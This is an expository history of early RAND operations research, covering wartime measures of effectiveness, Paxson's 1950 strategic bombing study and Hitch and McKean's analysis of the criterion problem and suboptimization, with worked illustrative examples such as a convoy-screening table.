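# The criterion problem and suboptimization in early RAND operations research

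## What was operations research, and what was RAND's part in it?

Operations research is the use of scientific and mathematical methods to help choose among courses of action. Britain and the United States first organized it during the Second World War, when scientists working beside military commanders studied how to search for submarines, arrange bombers in formation and set the fuzes on depth charges. After the war, the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, did research mainly for the U.S. Air Force. Its staff extended operations research to longer-range choices, such as which bombers to develop and how to base them, and called the extension systems analysis.

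In the early 1950s, two RAND economists, Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, argued that the weakest part of operations research was how analysts chose the test for judging one option better than another. They called this the criterion problem and tied it to suboptimization, in which one part of an organization optimizes within its own remit. Similar problems have since arisen in counting enemy dead in Vietnam and in training AI systems. Hitch and McKean encountered the problem in a narrower setting, as RAND tried to apply a successful wartime practice to different kinds of problems.

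### Measures of effectiveness

Operations research started in Britain, where it was called operational research. According to the Royal Air Force's official history, one early group, the Stanmore Research Section, was formed in August and September 1939. In an early American textbook, *Methods of Operations Research*, Morse and Kimball (1951), two veterans of the U.S. Navy's own group, describe the subject as a scientific way of giving executives a "quantitative basis for decisions" about the operations they control. The scientist supplies the numbers, and the executive considers them along with factors that can't be quantified, such as politics, morale and tradition, before deciding.

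Operations researchers' central tool was the measure of effectiveness, a number for how well an operation serves its purpose. One such measure was the exchange rate, which is enemy losses divided by one's own. For American fighters against Japanese fighters in 1943 and 1944, it was about ten.

Raw counts of sightings could mislead planners. In one patrol area, planning officers saw that most sightings of submarines came close to shore, and they might well have sent more aircraft there. But three-quarters of the flying already took place in the inner zone and less than 1 per cent in the outer, and an hour of flying in the inner zone produced only a tenth as many sightings as an hour in the outer. Morse and Kimball estimated that moving 2,000 flying hours a month outward would roughly double the sightings if the submarines did not change their behavior. But once commanders spread the flying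 more evenly, submarine crews in the outer zone grew warier and sightings per hour there fell, though they stayed at about three times the inshore rate.

The arming of merchant ships best shows how much a conclusion can depend on the measure chosen. At the beginning of the war, aircraft were seriously damaging British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The obvious answer was to put anti-aircraft guns and crews aboard, and some ships got them. But commanders needed the guns in many other places, and crews with the little training that merchant ships could spare hardly ever hit anything. People argued over the programme for nearly a year. When analysts went through the combat reports, they found that the gunners had shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which seemed to be decisive evidence against the guns.

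The analysts reconsidered and decided that they had been using the wrong measure, since the guns were there to protect the ship. They then compared ships that fired guns with ships that had none or did not fire them. Bombing in low-level attacks was considerably less accurate when the guns were firing, and the dive-bombing figures suggested the same effect. By Morse and Kimball's account, the guns cut a ship's chance of sinking by more than half, which more than justified their cost.

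In a hundred attacks on armed ships, the gunners would shoot down about four aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on an undefended ship had a one in five chance of sinking it. A hundred attacks would then sink twenty undefended ships but fewer than ten defended ones. Over those hundred attacks, the guns' contribution would be about four aircraft shot down by the first measure, and more than ten ships and their cargoes saved by the second.

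This evidence is open to criticism. A crew taken by surprise was probably less likely to fire and more likely to lose its ship, which would make the guns look more effective than they were. Morse and Kimball themselves warn that operational data are observations rather than experiments, and that naive statistics can lead to serious errors. They also do not report an estimate of what the same guns would have done elsewhere. Still, halving the risk is a large effect, and the only question was whether to install the guns.

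The better measure also depended on the enemy. By April 1945 Japanese pilots were deliberately diving into American ships, and the U.S. Navy (1945) reported that anti-aircraft fire had scared off a large share of earlier attackers but no longer had that effect. A suicide plane would almost inevitably hit unless the gunners shot it down or crippled it, so the number of aircraft shot down was a sensible measure against these attacks.

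A measure of effectiveness could also leave out the price. Early in the Atlantic war, the Allies tried hanging anti-torpedo nets from booms along the sides of merchant ships. The nets stopped some 85 per cent of one type of German torpedo and 20 per cent of another. Submarines carried the two types in a ratio of about 60 to 40, so the nets would stop 59 per cent of the torpedoes that struck them, or 44 per cent of all hits, because they covered only three-quarters of the ship. This seemed a strong case, and about 600 ships received nets. Results then came in for 25 of those ships that submarines had torpedoed, of which only ten were known to have had their nets out. By Morse and Kimball's figures, fitting the nets had cost about twice as much as the ships and cargoes they saved were worth, not counting maintenance.

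An *objective* is what the decision-maker wants to achieve, which in these cases was ships and cargoes that arrive. A *criterion* is the test the analyst uses to rank the options. It usually stands in for an objective that nobody can compute, as a ship's chance of surviving an attack stood in for everything the Allies wanted from their shipping. A *constraint* is a limit that any acceptable option must respect, such as the number of guns and trained crews available. *Optimization* is the search for the option that scores best on the criterion within the constraints. The search takes the criterion as given, so an analyst who optimized aircraft shot down would have taken the guns off the ships, even with perfect mathematics.

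Morse and Kimball wrote that in many cases settling the criteria solves much of the problem. They granted that this is not always easy. A traffic system, for example, might be judged by fewer accidents, by more traffic, or by the ratio of the two. They advised that the executive must help choose the criteria. They offered no general method for doing so, and they seldom needed one in wartime.

### How RAND began

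RAND grew out of General Henry "Hap" Arnold's fear that the scientists who had been so useful to him would go back to universities and industry. Arnold commanded the Army Air Forces and expected a future of intercontinental missiles. On 1 October 1945 he met executives of the Douglas Aircraft Company at Hamilton Field, near San Francisco. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, Arnold told them that he had thirty million dollars left from his wartime research budget, and he pledged ten million of it to Douglas for a new group of civilian researchers, enough to run the group for a few years without pressure to show early results. The name RAND came from "research and development".

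By March 1946 Project RAND was a separate division of Douglas. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) quotes its contract, which called for a continuing programme of study that would give the Air Force "independent objective analyses". In practice that meant advice on how to conduct intercontinental air warfare and what equipment to use. Within two years RAND had more than two hundred professionals working on satellites, atomic propulsion, new materials and the effects of nuclear bombs. Douglas thought that its privileged link to the Air Force was hurting its chances of winning aircraft contracts, and the researchers disliked the company's product-minded culture. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation, with a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation.

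The intellectual ambition behind RAND was older than the organization. Warren Weaver, a mathematician and foundation official, had run the wartime Applied Mathematics Panel, which put mathematicians to work on military problems. One of its larger projects studied how best to use the new B-29 bomber. Weaver wanted every part of that problem studied together, but *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* recounts that the Army Air Forces' leaders cared mostly about the flight tests and had no interest in the work meant to combine the parts.

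In his end-of-war report, Weaver imagined a colonel who has to pick one radar bombsight for development and, to choose well, must weigh accuracy, enemy targets, supply, training, war plans and the cost of doing the same job some other way. Weaver then imagined a "Tactical-Strategic Computer" that would take in the variables bearing on a mission and work out how each choice affected the result. It might even run through all the combinations to find the best. Military analysts came to call the quantity they wanted "military worth", a single value for comparing a bombsight with a fuel tank. Weaver knew the machine was a fantasy, but he argued that somebody would compare the options anyway, "by analysis, or magic, or blind guess", and that analysis was the best of the three.

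John Williams, who headed RAND's mathematics division and had worked with Weaver's panel, wrote in a 1947 memo that wartime successes with small pieces of warfare suggested that one might treat the entire subject in the same way. Hounshell takes such statements at face value and describes RAND as pursuing a "science of warfare". *The mathematical management of uncertainty* gives a more modest reading, in which mathematics traced the consequences of assumptions that planners already held and showed which uncertainties mattered. The panel's own work supports this reading. Its statisticians once compared eight .50-calibre guns with four 20 mm guns for a fighter attacking a bomber from behind. The .50-calibre guns came out ahead under four of the statisticians' five assumptions about vulnerability, the 20 mm guns came out ahead under the fifth, and Weaver called the study "necessarily inconclusive".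 Williams's memo sounds more hopeful. Both attitudes were probably present at RAND from the start, and a reader of its early work has to ask which one shaped a given study.

### Why the economists came

A value for military worth has to reflect what a weapon is for and what else the money could buy, and engineers had no special training in either question. Early in 1947 Olaf Helmer, a mathematician and logician at RAND, suggested that the organization was too narrow, since military problems also raised questions that economists and political scientists might handle better. Williams took up the idea, and in September RAND held a meeting in New York. RAND's *New York Conference of Social Scientists* (1948), the published record, describes the meeting as the first step toward a social science programme.

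Charles Hitch led RAND's economics division from 1948 to 1961, as Watts (2017) notes in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*. Before the war he had taught at Oxford, where he and R. L. Hall studied how firms actually set their prices. He later introduced programme budgeting at the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, and then became president of the University of California. Roland McKean was a RAND economist who also applied cost-benefit analysis to water projects. Hitch and McKean's *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) brought together arguments they had made separately over the previous decade.

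### From combat problems to systems analysis

The economists at RAND found wartime methods under strain. To explain why, Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, returned to a typical wartime question, which was what formation bombers should fly when attacking targets deep in Germany. The type of aircraft (B-17s), their number, the bombs, the targets and the enemy's defences were all fixed. The criterion was obvious, either the fewest losses for a given amount of destruction or the most destruction for a given level of losses. Hitch pointed out that, for the same scale of attack, these two tests are logically equivalent and lead to the same formation.

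When an analyst advises on a bomber force for ten or fifteen years ahead, everything that was fixed in the wartime problem can vary. Even a greatly simplified problem has about ten variables, among them the aircraft's speed, range and altitude, the base system and the enemy defences. If each can take just two values, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to compare; with four values each, there are more than a million. The wartime problem, simplified to the same degree, had at most sixteen combinations.

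Guessing does not solve this problem. If ten uncertain factors matter, and the analyst's best guess about each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. An analyst who planned only for the best guesses would ignore nearly all the possible outcomes.

Systems analysis could still be very useful. Hitch gave the example of arming certain interceptors, fighters meant to stop incoming bombers. Each had an estimated 50 per cent chance of killing a bomber it intercepted, which most experienced officers considered very good. RAND's analysts looked at the cost of the whole system and found that getting an interceptor into firing position was so expensive that even heavy spending on armament hardly changed the total. More armament would raise the defence's killing power by nearly half and reduce aircraft performance by around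 5 per cent. The Air Force changed its doctrine after RAND presented the study.

But nobody could test that advice the way the wartime groups had tested theirs. The Navy's analysts worked close to the fighting, and the *ORG Summary Report* (1945) records that more than a third of the group's effort over 43 months went into field work. When they predicted that larger convoys would lose a smaller share of their ships, the authorities could try larger convoys and count the losses. In the Bay of Biscay, British analysts could follow a measure of search effectiveness month by month. It fell to about a fifth of its former level in the late summer of 1942, after German submarines began carrying receivers that picked up British radar, and it recovered in 1943 as aircraft got a new radar that the receivers could not detect. With figures like these, analysts would soon have found out if they were wrong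 about what worked.

Morse and Kimball had acknowledged that statistical study needs many operations that are roughly alike, and they thought even a classical land battle was too rare and too complicated for it. Nuclear war was far less suited to it. The interceptor study concerned defence against one massive atomic strike, or a very few, and the country hoped that none would ever happen. Hitch conceded that, judging by results, the case for analysis of these broad problems was "comparatively unproved". But he argued that unaided intuition did worse, because such a problem spans so many fields that nobody is an expert in all of them.

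That is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it doesn't protect against a bad criterion. An analyst who had counted the wrong thing might not find out until after the Air Force had bought the bombers, or might never find out. The economists encountered this problem in RAND's first large systems analysis, the strategic bombing study that Edwin Paxson completed in 1950.

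## What went wrong in RAND's strategic bombing study of 1950?

RAND began the study in 1946 because the Air Force wanted quick advice on the bombers it had or would soon get, and because RAND's mathematicians wanted to turn Weaver's idea of military worth into a working science. According to Watts, the first results dealt almost entirely with the aircraft's weight, payload, engines and wings. By June 1947 the team was also estimating the chances, for dates out to 1955, that bases would be usable, that a bomber would get through Soviet defences, that its crew would find the target, and that the bomb would work and hit.

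Edwin Paxson, a mathematician who had served on Weaver's wartime panel, took over the core of the work in mid-1947. He set out to express every part of a single atomic attack on Soviet industry in mathematical form. Finding the best aircraft alone required well over a hundred equations. Each time the team solved one part of the problem, it ran into further complications, and by 1949 nobody could say when the work would end. That June, the Air Force asked RAND what diameter a new atomic bomb should have. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, used the request to press Paxson for something definite by January 1950.

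### One strike and three ratios

Paxson responded by narrowing the question to which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in the first strike. He assumed a fixed amount of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in atomic bombs) and a fixed budget for buying a bomber force and keeping it at strength for four years. RAND completed the report, R-173, in March 1950, after the team had worked through about 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber.

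The team ranked the aircraft by damage per dollar, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. Total spending was fixed and losses didn't count in the first ratio, so the aircraft that could do the most damage within the budget ranked highest on it.

Turboprop bombers scored best on all three measures. (A turboprop's gas turbine turns a propeller, while a turbojet pushes the aircraft with its exhaust.) A bomber weighing about 107,000 pounds at take-off did the most damage per dollar and per pound lost, while one of about 170,000 pounds did the most damage per crew lost.

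Those weights differ because they rest on different ways of counting losses. Losing a big bomber is worse than losing a small one if losses are counted by the pound, but the two losses are equal if they are counted by the crew, so the bigger aircraft looks better. Paxson's team could compute both answers from the same model and data. But choosing between one aircraft and another nearly 60 per cent heavier depended on how much the Air Force valued a crew, which the equations could not determine.

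Paxson recommended cheap turboprops that would fly without refuelling and perform just well enough to bomb the Soviet Union's main industries. Most senior Air Force officers were pilots, and they hated the study. By Hounshell's account, they had hoped for a bomber that would far surpass existing aircraft.

### The Air University's objections

The harshest critic was General George Kenney, who commanded the Air University, the Air Force's centre for officer education. In June 1950 he wrote to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, that he was dismayed by R-173's "budget" bombers. He also had his staff write a detailed critique.

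The staff argued first that turboprops won because Paxson had assumed small budgets, and that jets would be more efficient if the Air Force had more money. Watts does not give their calculation, but a limited supply of bombs could produce this result. In an invented example, the Air Force has 100 bombs and each aircraft carries one. A cheap bomber costs one unit and gets through half the time, and a jet costs two units and gets through 80 per cent of the time. With 60 units to spend, 60 cheap bombers would deliver 30 bombs and 30 jets would deliver 24. With 200 units, the Air Force could buy 200 cheap bombers but arm only 100 of them, which would deliver 50 bombs, while 100 jets would deliver 80.

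The staff also objected that the study considered only a single strike. A bomber that comes home can fly again, and Paxson had given this "salvage" value no weight. The Air University thought that a study of several strikes would probably favour the jet. This objection applies most fully to damage per dollar, under which a bomber that crashed after dropping its bomb scored as well as one that returned. The other two ratios counted losses, so a bomber that survived scored better, but they gave no credit for anything it might do afterwards.

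Watts's more basic complaint is that ranking bombers by the damage they do in one all-out attack ignores other ways of using them. A limited first strike might have induced Moscow to halt an offensive in Europe, and American bombers might have attacked Soviet nuclear forces instead of cities.

### Criterion, scenario and data

These criticisms are of different kinds, and they would call for different repairs.

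The best-known fault in the data concerned air combat. Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade used game theory to model duels between American bombers and Soviet interceptors. They calculated that an interceptor in a given position relative to the bomber would have a 60 per cent chance of shooting it down. In the Second World War, interceptors in roughly that position had succeeded about 2 per cent of the time. The wartime rate might not have held in the later 1950s, when fighters would have better weapons, and the American interceptors in Hitch's example had an estimated 50 per cent chance. But the model's estimate was thirty times the rate in the only available evidence, so it was not a reliable basis for predicting how many bombers would survive.

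That number also affects how much the single-strike assumption matters. Suppose 100 bombers set out, each meets one interceptor in that position on the way in, and all that get through come home. At 60 per cent, 40 reach their targets, and if those 40 go out again, 16 get through. At 2 per cent, the figures are 98 and 96. A second strike would add 40 per cent to the number of attacks in the first case and nearly double it in the second, so an analyst who believed the high figure would see less reason to worry about leaving out later strikes. Other RAND work also assumed heavy losses. *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* notes that the assumptions then current put bomber losses "at a very high level", rising steadily with the distance flown over enemy defences.

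Other figures in the study were also weak. The newest target information available to American planners came from German aerial photographs of 1942 and 1943, and aircrews could not be certain of finding some Soviet cities. Hounshell also writes that the study ignored how little fissile material the United States had. That can't be quite right, since Paxson's question assumed a fixed amount, though he may have set it too high.

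The scenario also went out of date quickly. Paxson's team assumed that American bombs would still be fission weapons in 1960, with yields in the thousands of tons of TNT. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952 and had hydrogen bombs in service by 1955. Budgets changed even sooner. President Truman had proposed $14.3 billion for defence in the 1950 fiscal year. North Korea invaded the South three months after RAND finished R-173, and the Defense Department's budget grew to more than $47 billion for 1951 and more than $60 billion for 1952.

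It would be unfair to blame Paxson for not foreseeing Korea, because his scenario was close to what his chief critic, Kenney, expected. In a letter to Vandenberg that April, Kenney (1950) assumed that money would be short and warned that air defences would be inadequate by 1952 within the budgets he could foresee. He also expected the opening atomic attack to be the main American move in a war, and hoped that it might force the Soviet Union to accept terms. But Kenney also considered what would follow if that attack failed, which he thought would be either defeat or a long war ending in stalemate. Paxson's team assumed the same budget and the same single strike in all 400,000 combinations.

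Better forecasts and combat data would not have corrected the study's criterion. The Air Force wanted to deter a war or, failing that, to win it, and the study used first-day damage as a proxy for both. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan had warned RAND about this problem in 1948, when he argued that nobody could define military worth without considering the total objectives of military action. The ratios for pounds and crews were also flawed because they held neither damage nor losses constant, so a force that achieved little could score well by losing almost nothing. Hitch and McKean later treated this as a general weakness of ratio tests.

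Some of these faults were also easier to find than others. Wartime records showed that the combat estimate was wrong while the study was still under way, and the news from Korea showed that the budget assumption was wrong within months. Someone had to argue that first-day damage was the wrong thing to maximize, because no record or event was going to show it.

### Do the jets prove the Air Force right?

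The Air Force stayed with jets, and Watts thinks it was right to. His main evidence is the B-52, a jet that entered service in 1955. When he wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had 76 in its active inventory and expected to fly them until at least 2040.

The B-52's career strongly supports the Air University's point about surviving bombers. *Postwar Bombers*, an Air Force history, recounts how B-52s dropped conventional bombs in Southeast Asia from 1965 to 1973, including in an eleven-day campaign against Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972. The Air Force also adapted many B-52s to carry missiles that did not exist in 1950. None of these uses would have earned a point on Paxson's tests. Nobody could have predicted them in detail, but one could have predicted that a bomber would have some use other than one atomic strike.

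It is much less clear that the B-52 shows that Paxson's tests picked the wrong engine. The Air Force had chosen jет engines for it long before seeing R-173. *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion* traces that choice to October 1948, when the B-52 was still planned as a turboprop. On Thursday the 21st, Colonel Pete Warden, who managed bomber development at the Air Materiel Command, suggested to Boeing's engineers that they abandon the turboprop. On Monday they brought him a balsa-wood model and a 33-page proposal for a swept-wing jet, which he approved on his own authority. The next month the Air Force ordered 87 B-47s, its first all-jet bombers.

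Boeing's figures for the Dayton meeting were inconclusive. They compared two versions of the B-52 with the same gross weight after refuelling, 280,000 pounds. The turboprop had a range of 8,000 miles and the jet 6,750, but the jet's top speed in the target area was 536 miles an hour, against the turboprop's 500. Several engineering developments favoured the jet. Flight tests of the experimental B-47 showed only 75 per cent of the drag that optimistic forecasts had predicted. Refuelling in the air was getting easier, which made range less of a problem. Turboprop engines were late and mechanically complicated, and in 1949 a new turbojet, the J57, proved much more economical with fuel. Even so, *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion* concludes that nobody had unambiguous evidence for either kind of engine in the late 1940s. RAND was not alone in favouring turboprops. TIME reported on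 a Douglas design for a heavy bomber that would use turboprops if they were ready and turbojets otherwise.

An analyst who used Paxson's tests with accurate figures for drag, fuel consumption and refuelling might therefore have picked a jet, while one who used a much better criterion with the estimates of early 1948 might have picked the turboprop. A good outcome doesn't show that the criterion was good, especially since the war Paxson was planning for never took place. Long service doesn't settle the matter either, because the Soviet Union's turboprop bomber of the 1950s, the Tu-95, also stayed in use for decades.

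The Air Force was probably still right to refuse, because it would have been buying aircraft designed for one day of one war, based on a budget that was soon out of date. But the case against the criteria rests on what they left out and on the unexplained choice between pounds and crews, so it would be just as strong if the B-52 had failed.

### A broader question, and a retreat

Another RAND team had already begun a study in a different way. In December 1946 General Carl Spaatz, the head of the Army Air Forces, asked for a study of how to defend the United States against air attack. James Lipp, an aeronautical engineer, led the work, and RAND issued the revised report, RM-28, in February 1948. About half of its ten pages set out assumptions about the world: that a central aim of American policy must be to prevent a major war, that the Soviet Union was the only likely attacker, and that American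 law and tradition ruled out striking first without warning or provocation.

From there Lipp's team concluded that fully stopping a surprise atomic attack between 1952 and 1960 would be difficult or even impossible. Since one bomb could destroy a city, even a defence that stopped 90 per cent of the bombers would not prevent catastrophic damage. The team thought that the United States would have to rely mainly on keeping its own atomic forces ready, and that spending on first-class intelligence would buy more protection than spending the same amount on any defence system. Paxson's question excluded such an answer because it allowed only bombs and bombers.

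Watts admires RM-28, with good reason, but it avoided a bad criterion partly by not ranking anything. An analyst who has to say which system to buy must rank the options. The Air Force had wanted to know what kind of air defence it could afford, and Lipp's team did not propose one. By mid-1957 the United States had built a large one anyway, with 58 battalions of anti-aircraft missiles and 69 squadrons of all-weather interceptors.

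RAND tried again to analyse a whole field at once in Edward Barlow's air defence study, which it started before Paxson had finished. The study began with a plan for 54 component analyses, later cut to seven. RAND had become more careful about exposing its premises, and in March 1951 it gave the Air Force the study's main assumptions ahead of the detailed results and invited criticism of both the assumptions and the data (RAND 1951). But in Hounshell's judgment, Barlow's team could not make the comprehensive approach work either. RAND's analysts kept running into what they called the specification problem: what they were optimizing, what they ought to be optimizing, and whether anyone could optimize something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war.

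After Barlow's team finished in 1951, RAND's managers decided against further studies on that scale and told researchers to look for important component problems instead. Some of the later work kept parts of Paxson's framework. *A sensitivity study of a strategic air attack situation* (Johnson and Thompson, 1953) still assumed a single strike on the Soviet Union, but it varied the strength of Soviet defences and examined how much knowing that strength would help. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) took the bomber force largely as given and studied where to base it.

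The Air Force, for its part, rejected Paxson's bomber and embraced his method. It was competing with the Navy for money and for the atomic mission, and many officers saw that numbers with a scientific look would help. That made it more urgent to know what a good test would be, since narrowing the question did not remove the need to choose one. Hitch and five RAND colleagues had taken this up in January 1951, in an internal paper called *What Is the Best System?*

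## What is the criterion problem?

The criterion problem is the difficulty of choosing a criterion for comparing options so that the one that scores best also serves the real objective. In a 1951 paper, Hitch and his colleagues described this problem in RAND's own systems analyses, which combined the work of many specialists. They argued that specialized knowledge and long computations could not show which system was best without a valid criterion. According to Watts, who quotes the paper at length, they added that some supposed criteria were logically incorrect and would separate good systems from bad ones only by accident.

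### The missing utility function

The economists wrote that RAND would need a "Social Utility function" to find the best system outright. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. This one would have to score every possible bomber force by everything it did for the country and everything it cost. The economists said they did not have such a function and did not know how to derive one.

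They did offer a partial substitute. Suppose that social utility splits into two parts, a gain G (from Soviet targets destroyed, say) and a cost K:

U = G − K

If analysts compare only forces with the same K, the force with the largest G also has the largest U. So as long as more destruction is better, "most targets destroyed for a fixed budget" ranks those forces correctly, and nobody has to decide how many dollars a target is worth. The economists described such procedures as incomplete but consistent with the true function as far as they went. Analysts can't use the procedure to decide how large the budget should be, because that would require subtracting dollars from destroyed targets. In their 1960 book, Hitch and McKean still held that there was no generally acceptable way to do this.

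Gains and costs were each hard to measure, even separately. The economists saw "no escape from the need for judgment" in measuring gains, since the political goals for which a nation prepares for war are usually categorical. A country either stays independent or does not, so a count of factories destroyed does not measure how independent it is. The total cost in dollars represents labour, fuel and uranium that the country could have used for something else, but it leaves out the lives of the crews.

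Watts wrote in 2017 that nobody had successfully challenged what the economists said about social utility. He grants that this does not prove a social utility function is impossible to define, but the difference hardly matters to an analyst who has to recommend a bomber this year.

### The proximate criterion

Hitch (1953) brought the argument to a wider audience with *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, published in the profession's new journal. He argued that calculating with the wrong criteria amounts to answering the wrong questions. Operations research was then spreading into government and industry, and he warned that its quantitative methods might be "worse than useless" there unless analysts learned to evaluate criteria. McKean (1953) had elaborated the same argument a few weeks earlier in a lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*.

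McKean began with efficiency, which he thought meant nothing without an objective. He took an example from the economist Frank Knight. People call a steam engine efficient if it gives a lot of useful output for its input. Without the word "useful", every engine is 100 per cent efficient, because all the energy that goes in comes out in some form. An engine may also waste most of its fuel and still make good profits for the factory that owns it, so whether it is efficient depends on what somebody wants from it.

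An ideal analyst would work out how much profit, utility or welfare each option would bring and choose the option with the most. In real problems nobody can do this, so the analyst uses what McKean called a "proximate" criterion, an indicator that the analyst hopes will reflect changes in the quantity that matters.

He imagined a firm that makes industrial machinery and wants to compare ways of delivering parts to its customers. If its researchers could project profits, they could choose the method with the highest expected profit. If they couldn't, they might look for the most revenue at a given cost, the most deliveries at a given cost, or the cheapest way to make a fixed number of deliveries of a given type. Each could serve as the criterion, but only expected profit directly measures the firm's goal.

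McKean illustrated a bad criterion with a joke about a motorcycle policeman who ran a speed trap outside Chicago. The policeman kept catching the same motorist, who finally had his car souped up to do 120 miles an hour. The next time the policeman closed in, the motorist sped away, and the policeman was later found unconscious beside his smashed motorcycle. When he came to, he explained that he had nearly caught the speeder when his motorcycle suddenly stopped, so he had got off to see what was the matter. He had judged his own speed by the car's and mistaken its acceleration for his motorcycle stopping.

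In McKean's reading of the story, the policeman relied on how fast the gap between the two vehicles was changing. Suppose he was doing 80 miles an hour and the car ahead went from 70 to 120. A gap that had been closing at 10 miles an hour would start to widen at 40, as it would if he were standing still and the car were driving off at 40. The gap had probably been a good enough guide while no car could outrun him. The joke fits the point only loosely, since the policeman was mistaken about a fact, whereas an analyst with a bad criterion may have all the facts right. But both rely on a number that usually goes along with what matters, and both go wrong when it stops doing so.

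### The cost of a bad criterion

McKean used no symbols for this, but the distinction is easy to write down. Let U(x) be the true value of option x and C(x) its score on the criterion. The analyst chooses x_C, the option with the highest C, while the best option available is x*, the one with the highest U. The loss from relying on the criterion is

L = U(x*) − U(x_C)

The loss is never negative, and it is zero whenever the criterion puts the right option first, even if it ranks all the others wrongly. A criterion that ranks nearly all the options correctly can still produce a large loss if it puts a much worse option first.

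A convoy problem shows how this can happen. In a May 1956 address on fallacies in operations research, the mathematician Bernard Koopman used the example of the formations in which warships screen a convoy from submarines. He suggested judging a formation's defensive value by the probability that it would prevent submarines from penetrating the screen. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, replied that one could probably do best on this test by keeping all the ships in harbour. If that were ruled out, the answer would seem to be extremely dense screens, but then there would be few of them, and Hitch doubted that the Allies could move enough shipping across the Atlantic that way.

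Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Allies have 60 escorts and ten convoys ready to sail, each convoy carrying 100,000 tons of cargo. When submarines get through a convoy's screen, they sink 40 per cent of its cargo. The true objective would be broader than tonnage, but we can use cargo delivered as U here.

| Plan | Convoys that sail | C: chance of keeping submarines out | U: expected cargo delivered (thousand tons) |
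|---|---|---|---|
| Formation 1, six escorts per convoy | 10 | 40% | 760 |
| Formation 2, six escorts per convoy | 10 | 50% | 800 |
| Formation 3, six escorts per convoy | 10 | 60% | 840 |
| Formation 4, six escorts per convoy | 10 | 70% | 880 |
| Formation 5, six escorts per convoy | 10 | 80% | 920 |
| Dense screen, twenty escorts per convoy | 3 | 95% | 294 |
| All ships in harbour | 0 | 100% | 0 |

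C and U rank the five ordinary formations in the same order. An analyst who compared only those would choose Formation 5 and lose nothing, and might conclude that the criterion was excellent. An analyst who used the criterion to compare all seven plans would choose the harbour, and the loss would be 920,000 tons.

Any admiral would reject that answer and insist that some ships sail. The dense screen then scores best on the criterion, and the loss is still 626,000 tons. This mistake is more dangerous because it doesn't look absurd. A commander who saw only the column for C would learn that 95 per cent of convoys were getting across without a submarine breaking in, but not that seven of the ten had not sailed.

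A further constraint that all ten convoys must sail would bring the analyst back to Formation 5. But nobody would think to add it without first noticing that the criterion left out the flow of shipping, which was the reason for having escorts. Hitch therefore advised analysts to beware of any criterion to which they must keep adding constraints to prevent absurd results.

A proxy is safe when its error is bounded for every option. Suppose that C and U are in the same units and never differ by more than some amount e. Then the loss can't be more than 2e, because the best option's true value is at most e above its score, its score is no higher than the chosen option's, and the chosen option's score is at most e above its own true value. But the bound has to hold for strange plans as well as ordinary ones, and an analyst who can't compute U has no direct way to check that it does.

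### Incomplete optimization

A poor criterion is only one way analysis falls short. McKean defined full optimization as considering every possible use of one's resources, allowing for every event outside one's control, and maximizing the true utility function. He argued that all operations research fails on all three counts, and he called it incomplete optimization.

Analysts always leave out some options. The machinery firm might compare railroad shipment with a fleet of its own trucks and never think of air freight. McKean argued that even a careful analyst could not simply list all the close substitutes, because they often look nothing alike. Bookkeepers and overhead cranes compete for the same money in a firm, as pianos and gumdrops do in a household. Paxson's study had the same gap, since it never compared bombers with spending on intelligence.

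Analysts can also allow for only a few of the events they don't control. The firm's managers might move the plant, or business might suddenly expand on the West Coast. Suppose trucks would save the firm $10,000 a year if the plant stays where it is and cost it an extra $40,000 a year if the plant moves. Trucks are then the better choice on average only if the chance of a move is below one in five. The researchers in the delivery department may have no idea what that chance is, and even if they could estimate it, they would still have countless other contingencies to consider.

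The remaining defect is the criterion itself, which McKean thought was bound to be imperfect. He pointed out that even a business's aim to "maximize profits" has no definite meaning in an uncertain world. One policy might bring in $100,000 this year and $60,000 next year, while a second brings in $60,000 this year and $105,000 next year. The second brings in more altogether. But if the managers would need $1.20 next year to make up for giving up a dollar now, the first policy is worth $150,000 to them today and the second only $147,500. A third policy might have higher expected profits in both years but also some chance of a ruinous loss. Which policy "maximizes profits" depends on how the managers feel about waiting and risk, and McKean said that nobody knows these preferences any better than the utility function of a person or a government.

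Even managers who knew the ideal criterion would have to settle for a cruder one. They could hardly trace each delivery method's effect on sales, revenue and costs in every future year, so they might look for the cheapest way to deliver all parts within 48 hours. Under that test, delivering sooner counts for nothing. The test also leaves out whether the parts arrive in good condition and how the choice affects the cost of shipping everything else.

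McKean concluded that nobody could show that incomplete optimization generally leads toward what one wants to maximize, and that some of it might give worse results than flipping coins. This holds for the convoys in the table. Choosing among the seven plans at random would deliver 642,000 tons on average, while following the criterion would deliver none. With the harbour plan excluded, a random choice would average 749,000 tons and the criterion's choice would deliver 294,000.

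The table also suggests, though McKean did not spell this out, that repairing one defect can make the result worse. Considering more options cannot hurt if the criterion is sound, but if it is unsound, one of the added options may score well for the wrong reason. The analyst who considered only the five ordinary formations got the right answer partly because he did not think of the dense screen, and a more thorough colleague who included it would have got the wrong one. More computing power therefore does not correct a bad criterion and can make its effects worse.

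### Why analysts neglected the problem

Hitch complained in 1953 that the operations research literature had relatively neglected the criterion problem. He wrote that in practice analysts apparently "solved" it by taking the first plausible measure that came to mind. If they thought of several, they tried them all and compromised, or left the compromise to a commander.

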